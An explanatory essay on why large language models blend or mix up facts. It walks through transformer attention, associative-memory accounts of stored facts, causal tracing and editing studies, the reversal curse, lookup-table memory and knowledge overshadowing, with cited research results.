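# Why large language models produce mixed-up outputs: stored associations, context length and numerical precision

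## What is being claimed, and how does a language model produce text?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how probable each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers train the models on enormous collections of text. The models write fluently on almost any subject, but they make errors. Many of the errors look mixed up because each part of the answer seems to come from a real source, but the parts do not belong together.

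A common explanation is that the model holds a compressed, imperfect copy of its training text. The prompt, meaning the text a user supplies, brings up fragments of that copy, and the model joins them according to which words tend to follow which. Long prompts and coarse arithmetic supposedly make it easier for the wrong fragments to end up together. This is the lossy-database picture. ("Lossy" comes from data compression, where a lossy method discards some information for good and a lossless one allows exact recovery.)

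### Four claims and their sources

The explanation runs together four claims that could be true or false separately:

- (a) A model's outputs are pieces of stored text, joined statistically.
- (b) Something like an index finds the pieces.
- (c) A longer context, meaning all the text available to the model when it writes the next word, raises the chance of mixing.
- (d) Lower numerical precision, meaning coarser storage of the model's numbers, raises it too.

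The most famous wording of claim (a) comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the risks of ever-larger models. Bender and colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and without reference to meaning. They worried mainly that readers would see an intention behind the words. Older models predicted each word from the previous five or so, while newer ones use much longer stretches of text and stay on topic for paragraphs, which makes this mistake more tempting. Bender and colleagues argued that there is no intention because training supplied only the form of language. Their argument does not depend on the length of the stitched pieces, and they did not measure how much stitching occurs.

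The compression part is best known from *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023), an essay by a science-fiction writer. It describes a Xerox photocopier at a German construction company. A floor plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the photocopy gave 14.13 for all three. To save space, the machine stored a single image for patches that looked alike and reused it, and the three labels looked similar enough for this to happen. In Chiang's view, a model's false answers are the same sort of artifact, readable but wrong. But Chiang's version involves no stored fragments. The program keeps statistical regularities instead of words, so a search for an exact quotation would never find a match. That fits poorly with (a) and (b) as people usually state them.

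Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, shortened the idea to "lossy encyclopedia" and listed it among his "questionable analogies". When someone asked why a model could not write a starter project for a particular microcontroller and display, Willison replied that this was a question for a lossless encyclopedia, and that the remedy was to put a correct example in the prompt for the model to work from.

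The statistician Cosma Shalizi comes nearest to claim (b). His post *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025) compared the models to old library card catalogues, which put a reader in touch with other people's writing. A talk that grew out of the post, *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2026), classed generative AI as information retrieval and synthesis. Synthesis matters here because, according to the slides, models memorize some of their training text but also produce things they could never have memorized, and they mostly learn formulas, such as templates, conventions and genres. The economist Brad DeLong, who reposted the slides in *CROSSPOST* (DeLong, 2026), came closer to the popular picture in his own comments. He described a model as constantly jumping to whichever region of its training text is closest to the conversation so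 far.

So most of the writers behind this picture hold a weaker view than the popular version. In these texts, none of them blames errors on long prompts or low-precision arithmetic. Claims (c) and (d) seem to be extrapolations from the idea that the model's store is blurry, in which case longer prompts and less precise numbers should cause more errors. That is a reasonable guess, but whether it is right depends on how the model works.

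### One prompt, step by step

Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Suppose a user gives one this prompt:

*Ana lives in Lima and Ben lives in Oslo. Ben lives in the capital of*

The right continuation is "Norway". The steps below are the real ones, while the numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic small.

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If every word and the full stop each get one token, the prompt has 16 tokens. The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the token's hidden vector. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, dozens in a large model, and each layer adjusts them in two ways.

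The first adjustment is attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. From each hidden vector the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query works roughly like a search term, the key like a label, and the value like the content filed under that label. For token number $i$, and for every token $j$ up to and including it, the layer computes

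$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{im}}},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j .$$

The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query and key match. Each has $d$ entries, and dividing by the square root of $d$ keeps the scores in a workable range. The middle formula is the softmax, which turns any set of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. These shares, $a_{ij}$, are the attention weights. The output $o_i$ is the average of the tokens' values, weighted by their shares, and the layer adds a transformed version of this output to the hidden vector.

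If the query from the last token, "of", scores 4 against "Oslo", 2 against "Lima" and 0 against each of the other 14 tokens, the exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1. "Oslo" then gets 72% of the attention, "Lima" gets 10%, and the other 14 tokens share 18%. The query can tell the cities apart because an earlier layer has copied some information about "Ben" into the vector at "Oslo". Attention therefore returns a mixture dominated by the best match. In exact arithmetic no token's share is ever zero, so the mixture includes a little information from "Lima". Real layers run many of these operations in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values, and some focus much more sharply on their target than this.

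The second adjustment comes from the feed-forward layer, which works on each token's hidden vector separately. In its simplest form, it computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1h)$. It multiplies the vector $h$ by a large table of numbers, $W_1$, applies a simple function $\sigma$ that damps or removes negative results, and multiplies by a second table, $W_2$. By now the vector at "of" carries something like "capital" and "Oslo". Nothing in the prompt connects Oslo with Norway, so that connection has to come from the tables, and much of the research on stored facts has looked for it there.

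After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden vector into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If "Norway" has a logit of 9, "Peru" 6 and "Denmark" 5, and the other tokens have negligible probability, the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%.

The program then chooses a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Most chatbots instead sample, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, and two settings control the draw. The temperature divides the logits before the softmax; at a temperature of 2, the probability of "Norway" would fall to 74%. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold. Doubleword, a company that hosts models, uses a temperature of 1.0 and a threshold of 0.95 by default for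 the model GLM-5.1. With those settings, "Norway" alone falls just short of the threshold, so "Peru" is also kept and is drawn about one time in twenty. The user would then read that Ben lives in Ana's country, even though the model gave the right answer a much higher probability. None of the four claims covers this kind of error.

*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a blog post answering Chiang, offers a rival analogy based on this randomness. It compares training, which removes randomness from human writing, to a factory removing water from orange juice. Generation then adds some randomness back.

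Once the model has drawn "Norway", that word becomes token 17 and the procedure runs again. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the keys and values of the first 16 tokens have not changed. The software keeps them in memory, in the key-value cache, and computes new ones only for token 17. The cache grows with every token, and the model uses all of it to process each new one.

### What the weights hold and what the context holds

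The answer "Norway" depended on two facts. The model got the fact that Ben lives in Oslo from the context, and the fact that Oslo is the capital of Norway from its weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every user. If the two cities in the prompt were swapped, a working model would answer "Peru" with the same weights. Willison's advice about the microcontroller amounts to moving a fact from the weights to the context.

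A model's training text is far larger than its context. The model card *GLM-5*, for an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, lists 744 billion weights and 28.5 trillion tokens of training text, or about 38 tokens per weight. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a newsletter article on the successor GLM-5.2, gives a maximum context of 200,000 tokens for GLM-5 and 1 million for GLM-5.2. In a standard transformer, each token in the context also has its own keys and values, unlike the tokens in the training text.

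Claim (b) therefore has two parts, one about the context and one about the weights. Within the context, the model does look up information by query and key, although it retrieves a weighted average, whereas a library index would give a single location. This lookup cannot reach the training text. If a model also "looks up" facts in its weights, it must do so in some other way.

Hardware stores each number in the model's weights, hidden vectors and logits in a limited number of bits, so it rounds the number to a value those bits can express. Using fewer bits saves memory. vLLM's deployment guide *GLM 5.2* lists the minimum memory for that model as 1,786 gigabytes with 16-bit numbers and 893 gigabytes with 8-bit ones.

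### Three kinds of mixed-up output

People use "mixed up" for at least three different failures, and evidence about one of them may have no bearing on another.

A blend combines parts of two or more stored facts into a false one. The usual example is a reference that joins a real author to a title nobody has published. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) lists this among the routine forms of fabrication. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) reports a similar error it calls "author bricolage", in which a model recombines real-sounding surnames from the right field into an author list that no paper has.

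Language models still often invent references. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. The title matched no paper in four bibliographic indexes in 55.4% of all responses, and in 35.3% of responses from the five models released in 2026. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the author list was still wrong about half the time, typically because the model gave the correct first author but invented coauthors.

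These figures count all fabrications, though, and some may not be blends. In one response that Topaz and colleagues describe, a model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. The output alone can't show whether the model combined two stored records or made up the number, because PubMed numbers its records in sequence and a made-up number will usually belong to some paper.

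In a mix-up, the model takes a detail that belongs to one item in its context and attaches it to another. The correct information is in the context, and the error need not involve facts stored in the model's weights. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a person says that a recipe sounds very yummy, and the summary attributes that opinion to the assistant. The team also had annotators check 192 summaries written by Llama 3.3 70B. Most types of hallucination in their scheme, which includes swapped speakers and wrongly linked details, each appeared in roughly 15 to 30% of the summaries. The model used greedy decoding, so these errors cannot come from an unlucky draw like the one that put Ben in Peru.

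Commercial meeting assistants have the same problem. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, used an automated search to find questions that make these assistants fail. Speaker misattribution, overconfident paraphrase and unjustified quantification together made up over 60% of the failures it found. The strongest of three models failed on 5.2% of the questions and the weakest on 15.3%. Because the search targeted weaknesses, those rates probably overstate how often an ordinary user would see a failure.

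The remaining kind is a token sequence that a fault in the serving software has corrupted. In August 2025, some users of Claude asked questions in English and got answers containing stray Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced this to a misconfiguration on some of the company's servers, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Customers who reached Claude through other companies' cloud platforms did not have the problem, which suggests that the fault was in the machines running the model rather than in its weights. Anthropic rolled back the faulty configuration on 2 September and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

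## How does a model look up a fact stored in its weights?

The model in the last section got the link between Oslo and Norway from its weights. But the weights are tables of numbers, and no row is labeled "Norway". A much older and simpler kind of memory shows how such tables can still hold facts.

### The linear associative memory

The construction goes back to a 1972 paper by Teuvo Kohonen, as *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) notes. Each fact is a pair of vectors: a key $k_i$ (say, for "Oslo") and a value $v_i$ (for "Norway"). Multiplying every entry of the value by every entry of the key gives a table, written $v_ik_i^\top$. The memory $W$ is the sum of these tables over all the facts, and looking something up means multiplying $W$ by a query vector $q$:

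$$W=\sum_i v_i k_i^\top,\qquad Wq=\sum_i (k_i\cdot q)\,v_i .$$

The number $k_i\cdot q$ measures how well the query matches key $i$. The memory returns all its values at once, each in proportion to its match, so every item contributes something unless its key is exactly perpendicular to the query. A query for Oslo brings back mostly "Norway", but if the key for Stockholm points in a similar direction, it also brings back some of "Sweden". This unwanted part is called crosstalk, and the next section gives a numerical example.

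Perpendicular keys would prevent crosstalk, but at most $d$ vectors with $d$ entries can be perpendicular to one another, while the table has $d^2$ weights. The table can hold more pairs if the right answer only has to score higher than the other candidates. For random vectors, *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) proves that the number of pairs a table can hold grows as $d^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that every key has its own answer. If many keys share an answer, this simple table may hold only about $d$ pairs.

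Transformers contain two mechanisms of this general kind. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) treats attention as a short-term memory for the context and the feed-forward layer as a long-term one in the weights. If the rows of $W_1$ in the last section's feed-forward formula are keys and the columns of $W_2$ are values, the formula reads

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1h)=\sum_i \sigma(k_i\cdot h)\,v_i .$$

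The main difference from Kohonen's memory is $\sigma$, which in the simplest version sets negative matches to zero, so badly matching items add nothing to the output.

### What the keys respond to

A layer that has the form of a memory may not learn to work as one. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined what the keys in a trained model respond to. The model was small, with 247 million weights and 16 layers of 4,096 keys each, and was trained on text from Wikipedia. They sampled 160 keys, found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them.

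The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the patterns mostly concerned wording. For example, one key responded to text ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often concerned meaning, and one key there responded to text about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the token that followed its key's strongest example in up to 3.5% of cases. That is far above chance (0.0004%), but far too low for a key to retrieve the next word reliably.

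Each layer also summed many memories to produce its output, with a typical input activating between 10% and 50% of the layer's keys. In at least 68% of inputs, the layer's top-ranked next token differed from that of every memory in it. When the layer's top token did match a memory's, it was usually a very common word such as "the" or "of". These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model retrieves pieces of text and joins them end to end.

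### Tracing and editing a fact

Most of those keys had to do with words and topics, and the experiment did not follow any particular fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did that with a method they called causal tracing. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. They ran it three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

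- In the clean run, the model predicted "Seattle", and they recorded all its hidden vectors.
- In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" at the start, which usually spoiled the answer.
- In the restored run, they added the noise again but put back one hidden vector from the clean run, at one token and one layer.

If restoring a single vector brings back the right answer, that vector carries information the answer depends on. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject's name ("Needle") in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the output of a feed-forward layer at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. This suggested that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model supply the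 facts about a subject as soon as the model has read its name.

They then tested the idea by changing a fact. They treated the second table of one feed-forward layer as a linear associative memory, with the subject as the key. They searched for a value vector $v_*$ that would make the model give a new, false answer, and wrote the pair into the table $W$:

$$\hat W = W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top .$$

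Here $k_*$ is the subject's key, and $C$ summarizes which keys are common in ordinary text. Including $C$ keeps the change from disturbing other stored pairs more than necessary. The vector $\Lambda$ is chosen to make $\hat Wk_*$ equal $v_*$ exactly. They called the method ROME, for rank-one model editing.

On 7,500 false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the true one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. It still preferred the right answer for similar subjects 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary further training on the false fact lowered that figure to 40.4%. One edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The edited model then credited Curie with the first vaccine, but still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy. The edit must have changed something that affects many sentences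 the model might write about Curie, since changing one stored sentence would hardly have produced the vaccine claim.

### Recall in steps

If the feed-forward layers supply facts at the subject's name, something has to pick the right one and move it to the end of the prompt, where the model chooses the next token. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this by disabling parts of GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J while each model answered about 1,200 prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", whose answer is "Apple".

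The first experiment stopped the last token from attending to certain earlier tokens, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words ("is owned by") in earlier layers cut it by 35 to 45%. So the last token receives information about the kind of fact requested before it receives information about the subject.

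Meanwhile, the vector at the subject's last token accumulates information related to the subject. Geva and colleagues converted this vector into its 50 highest-scoring tokens and compared them with words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the upper layers, nearly half the tokens matched. For "Iron Man", the tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Cancelling the output of the early feed-forward layers reduced the share of matching tokens by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

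Attention then extracts the answer. In 68.2% of the prompts, the answer was the top-ranked token in the output of at least one attention layer at the last position. Just before this extraction, it ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector. Attention also seems to store some of the knowledge. For about 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL, and 39% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a link between subject and answer in the weights of a single attention head (one of the parallel attention operations in a layer). These percentages are rough because, as they acknowledge, translating vectors from the middle of a model into tokens is only an approximation.

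Extracting a fact turned out to be messier than finding the subject and reading off the right attribute. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) split the final logits of Pythia-2.8B, an open research model, into the parts contributed by each attention head and each group of words in the prompt. Their example prompt was "The Colosseum is in the country of".

Some heads attended to the subject and raised the scores of things connected with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome. Others attended to "country of" and raised the scores of countries in general, including Italy and Spain, whatever the subject was. Mixed heads did both. The feed-forward layers at the last token also raised the scores of countries in general. Most of these contributions could not have produced the answer alone, but all of them raised Italy's score, so Italy had the highest total.

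The heads that read the subject often respond to it regardless of the question. For example, one of them still promoted "basketball" when the prompt was "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The wrong candidates near the top of the list therefore tend to fit either the subject or the question, and a blended answer would probably combine such candidates. However, Chughtai and colleagues used a small data set written by hand and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens.

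### Newer models

GPT-2 dates from 2019, but later work has repeated some of the experiments on newer models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) applied causal tracing to 17 models, including Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Llama mostly behaved like GPT-2. In the Qwen models, restoring the output of early attention layers had an unusually large effect, so the researchers concluded that these models store many of their facts in attention layers.

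Their tests disagreed, however. In one, they restored the subject's vector but held a single attention or feed-forward layer in its corrupted state. Doing this to the seemingly crucial attention layer in Qwen2.5-1.5B reduced the rescue effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for the corresponding feed-forward layer. In the other, they switched layers off completely, and early attention looked important again. Choe and colleagues trust the second test more, because information can travel around a single blocked attention layer. The results do not settle whether this explains the disagreement or whether early attention assembles the subject's name from its tokens while the feed-forward layers still supply most of the facts.

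The location at the end of the subject's name seems robust. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found it even in models that fill in blanked-out tokens instead of writing from left to right, although recall was more spread out in those models.

The idea that a fact sits in one layer has held up less well. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested 2,000 facts on each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. When they asked for Angela Merkel's mother tongue, for example, they let only some layers process her name and gave the others vectors from a run about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need those other layers.

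Most facts needed several layers. The average path had about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial vector as one, and 79% of the Qwen paths skipped at least one layer. In 44.5% of the Llama cases, the model failed if later layers received only the finished vector and not the intermediate ones. For more than 80% of the facts, Hochman and colleagues also found a different, usually deeper set of layers that could do the same job, but they don't know whether the model ever uses these backups in normal operation.

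All of these experiments require access to a model's internals. The largest model that Choe and colleagues tested had 14 billion weights, while GLM-5 has 744 billion. The broad outline probably applies to models as large as GLM-5, since it has held across several model families, but the details may well differ.

### How much fits

The theory of associative memories predicts that storage capacity should grow in proportion to the number of weights. Two groups have measured the capacity per weight. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people, which gave their birth dates, universities, employers and other details. Because they had generated the facts, they knew exactly how much information the facts contained. The models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when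 it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can store 2 gigabytes of facts.

*How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) used random sequences of tokens instead. It calculated how much the trained model shortens a description of the data. As the amount of data grew, the total saving levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

The results probably differ mainly because the two groups counted different things. Random sequences have no grammar or other regularities, so a model can learn only the sequences themselves, and every bit it learns adds to the total. A model trained on biographies also has to learn how sentences express a birth date or an employer, and to connect each attribute with the right name. That takes up weights too, but Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the information in the facts. The training and measurement methods also differed,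 so the gap of 1.6 bits is not an exact measure of the capacity used to learn English.

### Is it an index?

Unlike an ordinary index, a model stores facts in its weights as overlapping entries, finds them by approximate match, and returns something even when the fact it is looking for is missing.

In an associative memory, every fact contributes to the same table, so no fact has a separate record. Similarly, recalling one fact in Llama and Qwen takes several layers that also serve many other facts. The key is inexact too, because the vector for "Space Needle" depends on the words before it. Meng and colleagues had to average that vector over 50 random openings before they could use it as a key.

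The mechanism has no equivalent of "not found". Multiplying a table by a query always gives some vector, and the softmax always gives probabilities for the next token. A model can write "I don't know", but it has to learn that output like any other. The heads that promote countries in general will do so for an invented monument as well as for the Colosseum, which may partly explain why invented answers are so often of the right type.

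Recall also depends on the surrounding text. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) studied why Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, answers more factual questions correctly when it first writes out its reasoning. The reasoning rarely contained logical steps and often just mentioned related facts. The researchers collected those facts and put them in front of the question. With the same weights and with reasoning switched off, the model did considerably better with this prompt than with dummy versions of it.

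### One direction only

Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models trained on "A is B" often cannot complete "B is". GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Models trained on invented facts in one direction also failed in the other, so the gap may not be fully explained by training text mentioning celebrities far more often than their parents. When a fact was in the prompt, the models could use it in both directions.

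Training explains much of this. Learning to predict the next token of "A is B" strengthens the prediction of B from A. It does not directly reinforce the prediction of A from B, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified one-layer model, the weights needed for the reverse direction stay at zero. The mechanism that Chughtai and colleagues describe also works one way, since the heads that extract B from A's vector do not help the model get from B to A. Meng and colleagues ran into the same limit in 2022, when they needed two separate edits to change a fact in both directions.

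Other training methods, such as hiding words anywhere in a sentence and having the model fill them in, can reduce the problem. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared such methods on four benchmarks in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. Reverse recall worked only if training had made the model predict A as well as B. Even then, the model seemed to store the two directions as separate entries rather than as a single fact that could be read both ways.

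The reversal curse makes a model resemble an index in one respect. A telephone directory also lets you look up a number by name, but not the reverse. The reversal curse is harder to reconcile with the claim that a model stores text, because anyone who had the sentence "A is B" on file could search it for B.

### Where a fact sits and where to change it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit, assuming that a fact is best changed where tracing locates it. On average, their edits did work best in the middle layers that tracing had picked out. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Hase and colleagues, found that the layers tracing identifies are often not the ones where editing works best, and that editing a different layer can change the fact just as well.

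Hochman and colleagues suggest an explanation. If the subject's vector has to pass through several necessary steps, an edit at any of them can change the answer, whether or not the knowledge comes from that step. A successful edit therefore shows that the model's answer depends on the edited layer, but not that the fact was stored there. This weakens the conclusion that Meng and colleagues drew from their edits.

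### A model with a real lookup table

In January 2026, researchers at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek described a transformer with an actual index in it. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, argued that ordinary models waste effort by imitating lookup with computation. An ordinary model can take about six layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" is a particular person. Their addition, called Engram, looks up short phrases directly:

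1. It takes the last two and the last three tokens of the text, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
2. Fixed formulas, known as hash functions, turn each phrase into several row numbers in large tables.
3. It reads out the vectors in those rows and joins them into one vector $e_t$.
4. A gate compares the result with the model's hidden vector and decides how much of it to use.

The gate is a number between 0 and 1,

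$$\alpha_t=\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\bar h_t\cdot\bar k_t}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where $\bar h_t$ is the rescaled hidden vector and $\bar k_t$ is a rescaled key computed from $e_t$. The model multiplies the retrieved content by $\alpha_t$ before adding it. If the content does not fit the context, the gate is close to zero. In the examples that Cheng and colleagues show, it opens at the end of names and set phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

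The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so this part of the lookup is exact, as in a database. But unrelated phrases can map to the same row, which is why Engram uses several hash functions for each phrase. Like the associative memory, the tables also return something for every phrase, even one that never occurred in training, so the gate has to filter out bad results.

To see what the table contributes, Cheng and colleagues trained two models with 26.7 billion weights each on the same 262 billion tokens. Both divided their feed-forward layers into "experts", of which only a few run for any token. The Engram model had fewer experts and used the weights this freed, 5.7 billion of them, for the table. The scores are percentages:

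| Benchmark | Main content | Without table | With table |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | facts about people and things | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA | trivia questions | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| BBH | varied reasoning problems | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| HumanEval | short programs | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 |

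The largest gain in this list was in reasoning, while PopQA hardly moved, even though one would expect a lookup table to help most with plain facts. Cheng and colleagues think that the table saves the early layers from piecing together familiar phrases, which leaves more layers for everything else. As evidence, they found that the vectors in layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those in about layer 12 of the other model. The Engram model was also better at finding several items in a long text, scoring 97.0% against 84.2%.

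The table does hold facts. When the researchers switched it off in the finished model, scores on factual benchmarks fell to between 29 and 44% of their previous level, while reading comprehension scores fell only to between 81 and 93%. Part of the drop may come from removing a component the model had trained with. But the drop and the small gain on PopQA together suggest that many facts moved from the ordinary weights into the table, without the model learning many more facts.

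Engram has since gone into released models. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model from September that has 196 billion weights in its tables and looks up phrases of two, three and four tokens. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes a Qwen model with a similar component. The claim that something like an index finds stored pieces is literally true of this one component in these models. But the pieces are vectors attached to phrases a few tokens long, and the model still has to turn them into text with its attention and feed-forward layers, as before.

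## Why do stored facts blend into one another?

In models without a lookup table like Engram's, all the facts in the weights share the same tables of numbers, so looking one up also brings back a little of the others. The right answer usually still scores highest, but this depends on how similar the facts' keys are and how strongly training stored each fact.

### Two facts in one table

Take the associative memory from the last section and store two facts in it, with the keys

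$$k_1=(1,\,0),\qquad k_2=(0.6,\,0.8).$$

Both keys have length 1, and the match between them, $k_1\cdot k_2$, is 0.6. A query for fact 1 therefore returns $v_1+0.6\,v_2$. If the two values are perpendicular and equally long, the coefficients 1 and 0.6 act as scores, so $v_1$, the right answer, scores higher.

Fact 2 might be stored with twice the strength if it appeared twice as often in the training text. Although both stored facts are true, the same query would then return $v_1+1.2\,v_2$, which gives the wrong answer because $v_2$ has the larger weight. A query for fact 2 would return $2v_2+0.6\,v_1$, which still gives the right answer. In general, if fact 2 has $s$ times the strength of fact 1 and the keys match by $c$, a query for fact 1 gives the wrong answer whenever $sc>1$.

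A real model that worked like this would be hopeless. Some facts appear thousands of times as often as others, so even a match of 0.001 could be enough to lose a rare one. But training does more than add up pairs. It adjusts the weights to reduce errors, and for these two facts it could arrive at the table

$$W=v_1\,(1,\,-0.75)^\top+v_2\,(0,\,1.25)^\top ,$$

which returns exactly $v_1$ for the first key and exactly $v_2$ for the second, however often each fact appeared. The trouble is that a table for two-number keys can do this for only two facts. Any third key is a combination of the first two, so the table returns the same combination of $v_1$ and $v_2$ for it, whatever the correct value is. When there are more facts than the table can keep apart, training has to accept some errors. Errors on rare facts cost the least, because those facts seldom come up.

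### Crosstalk in a trained model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model*, found crosstalk in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights, trained on ordinary English text and code. The model represented each of its 4,096 tokens as a hidden vector of 256 numbers, so these vectors could not all be perpendicular.

When the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN", part of the prediction goes straight from the current token to the logits. The strongest direct link from "IN" makes "utions" more likely. That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the link can only make predictions worse.

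The model could complete the word anyway. The direct path, the attention layer and the feed-forward layer each favored a different wrong token, but all three scored "E" fairly high, so it had the highest total. Chughtai and colleagues had found the same kind of addition in the Colosseum prompt. In each group of links that Turner and colleagues examined, the most influential helpful link was at least ten times as strong as any harmful one. Crosstalk in this model is therefore real but mostly too weak to matter. However, these links join tokens and simple features, and a one-layer model has little room to store facts about people and places.

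### Frequent facts displace rare ones

A frequent association can displace a rarer one that shares part of its wording. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) call this overshadowing in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They asked OLMo, a model with public training text, for outstanding female AI scientists. Its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men, so it met the condition "AI scientist" but not "female".

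They also counted mentions in the training text and, for this question, found 431 for men and 0 for women. But OLMo's list also included Fei-Fei Li, a woman who works on AI, so the count must have missed something. Counts like these are too rough to establish how the error rate depends on frequency.

For their next study, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, made up the training data themselves. They built pairs of facts out of random tokens. The two facts in a pair shared most of their wording, $X$, and differed in a short distinguishing part, $x_a$ or $x_b$, and in the answer, $Y_a$ or $Y_b$. Fact type $a$ appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as type $b$. After training models on this data from scratch, they measured

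$$R=\frac{p(Y_a\mid X,x_b)}{p(Y_a\mid X,x_a)} .$$

$R$ is the probability that the model gives the popular answer to the rare question, where that answer is incorrect, divided by the probability that it gives that answer to the popular question, where it is correct. If these probabilities are 45% and 90%, $R$ is 0.5. The division adjusts for models that have not properly learned even the popular fact.

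$R$ rose in a straight line with the logarithm of three quantities: the frequency ratio, the relative length of the shared wording, and the size of the model. For frequency, the formula is

$$R(P)=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c},$$

where $P$ is the ratio and $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of the ratio adds the same amount to $R$, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 does as much harm as going from 50:1 to 100:1.

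"Length" here measures how much wording two facts share, not how long the context is. For example, a model completed the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is" with "Kim Jong Un". Zhang and colleagues count six tokens of shared wording and one distinguishing token, "singer". The relative length is therefore $(6+1)/1=7$, and six sevenths of the prompt would fit a statement about the country's leader equally well. In the two-fact table, more shared wording would bring the keys closer together, while a higher frequency ratio would strengthen the wrong value.

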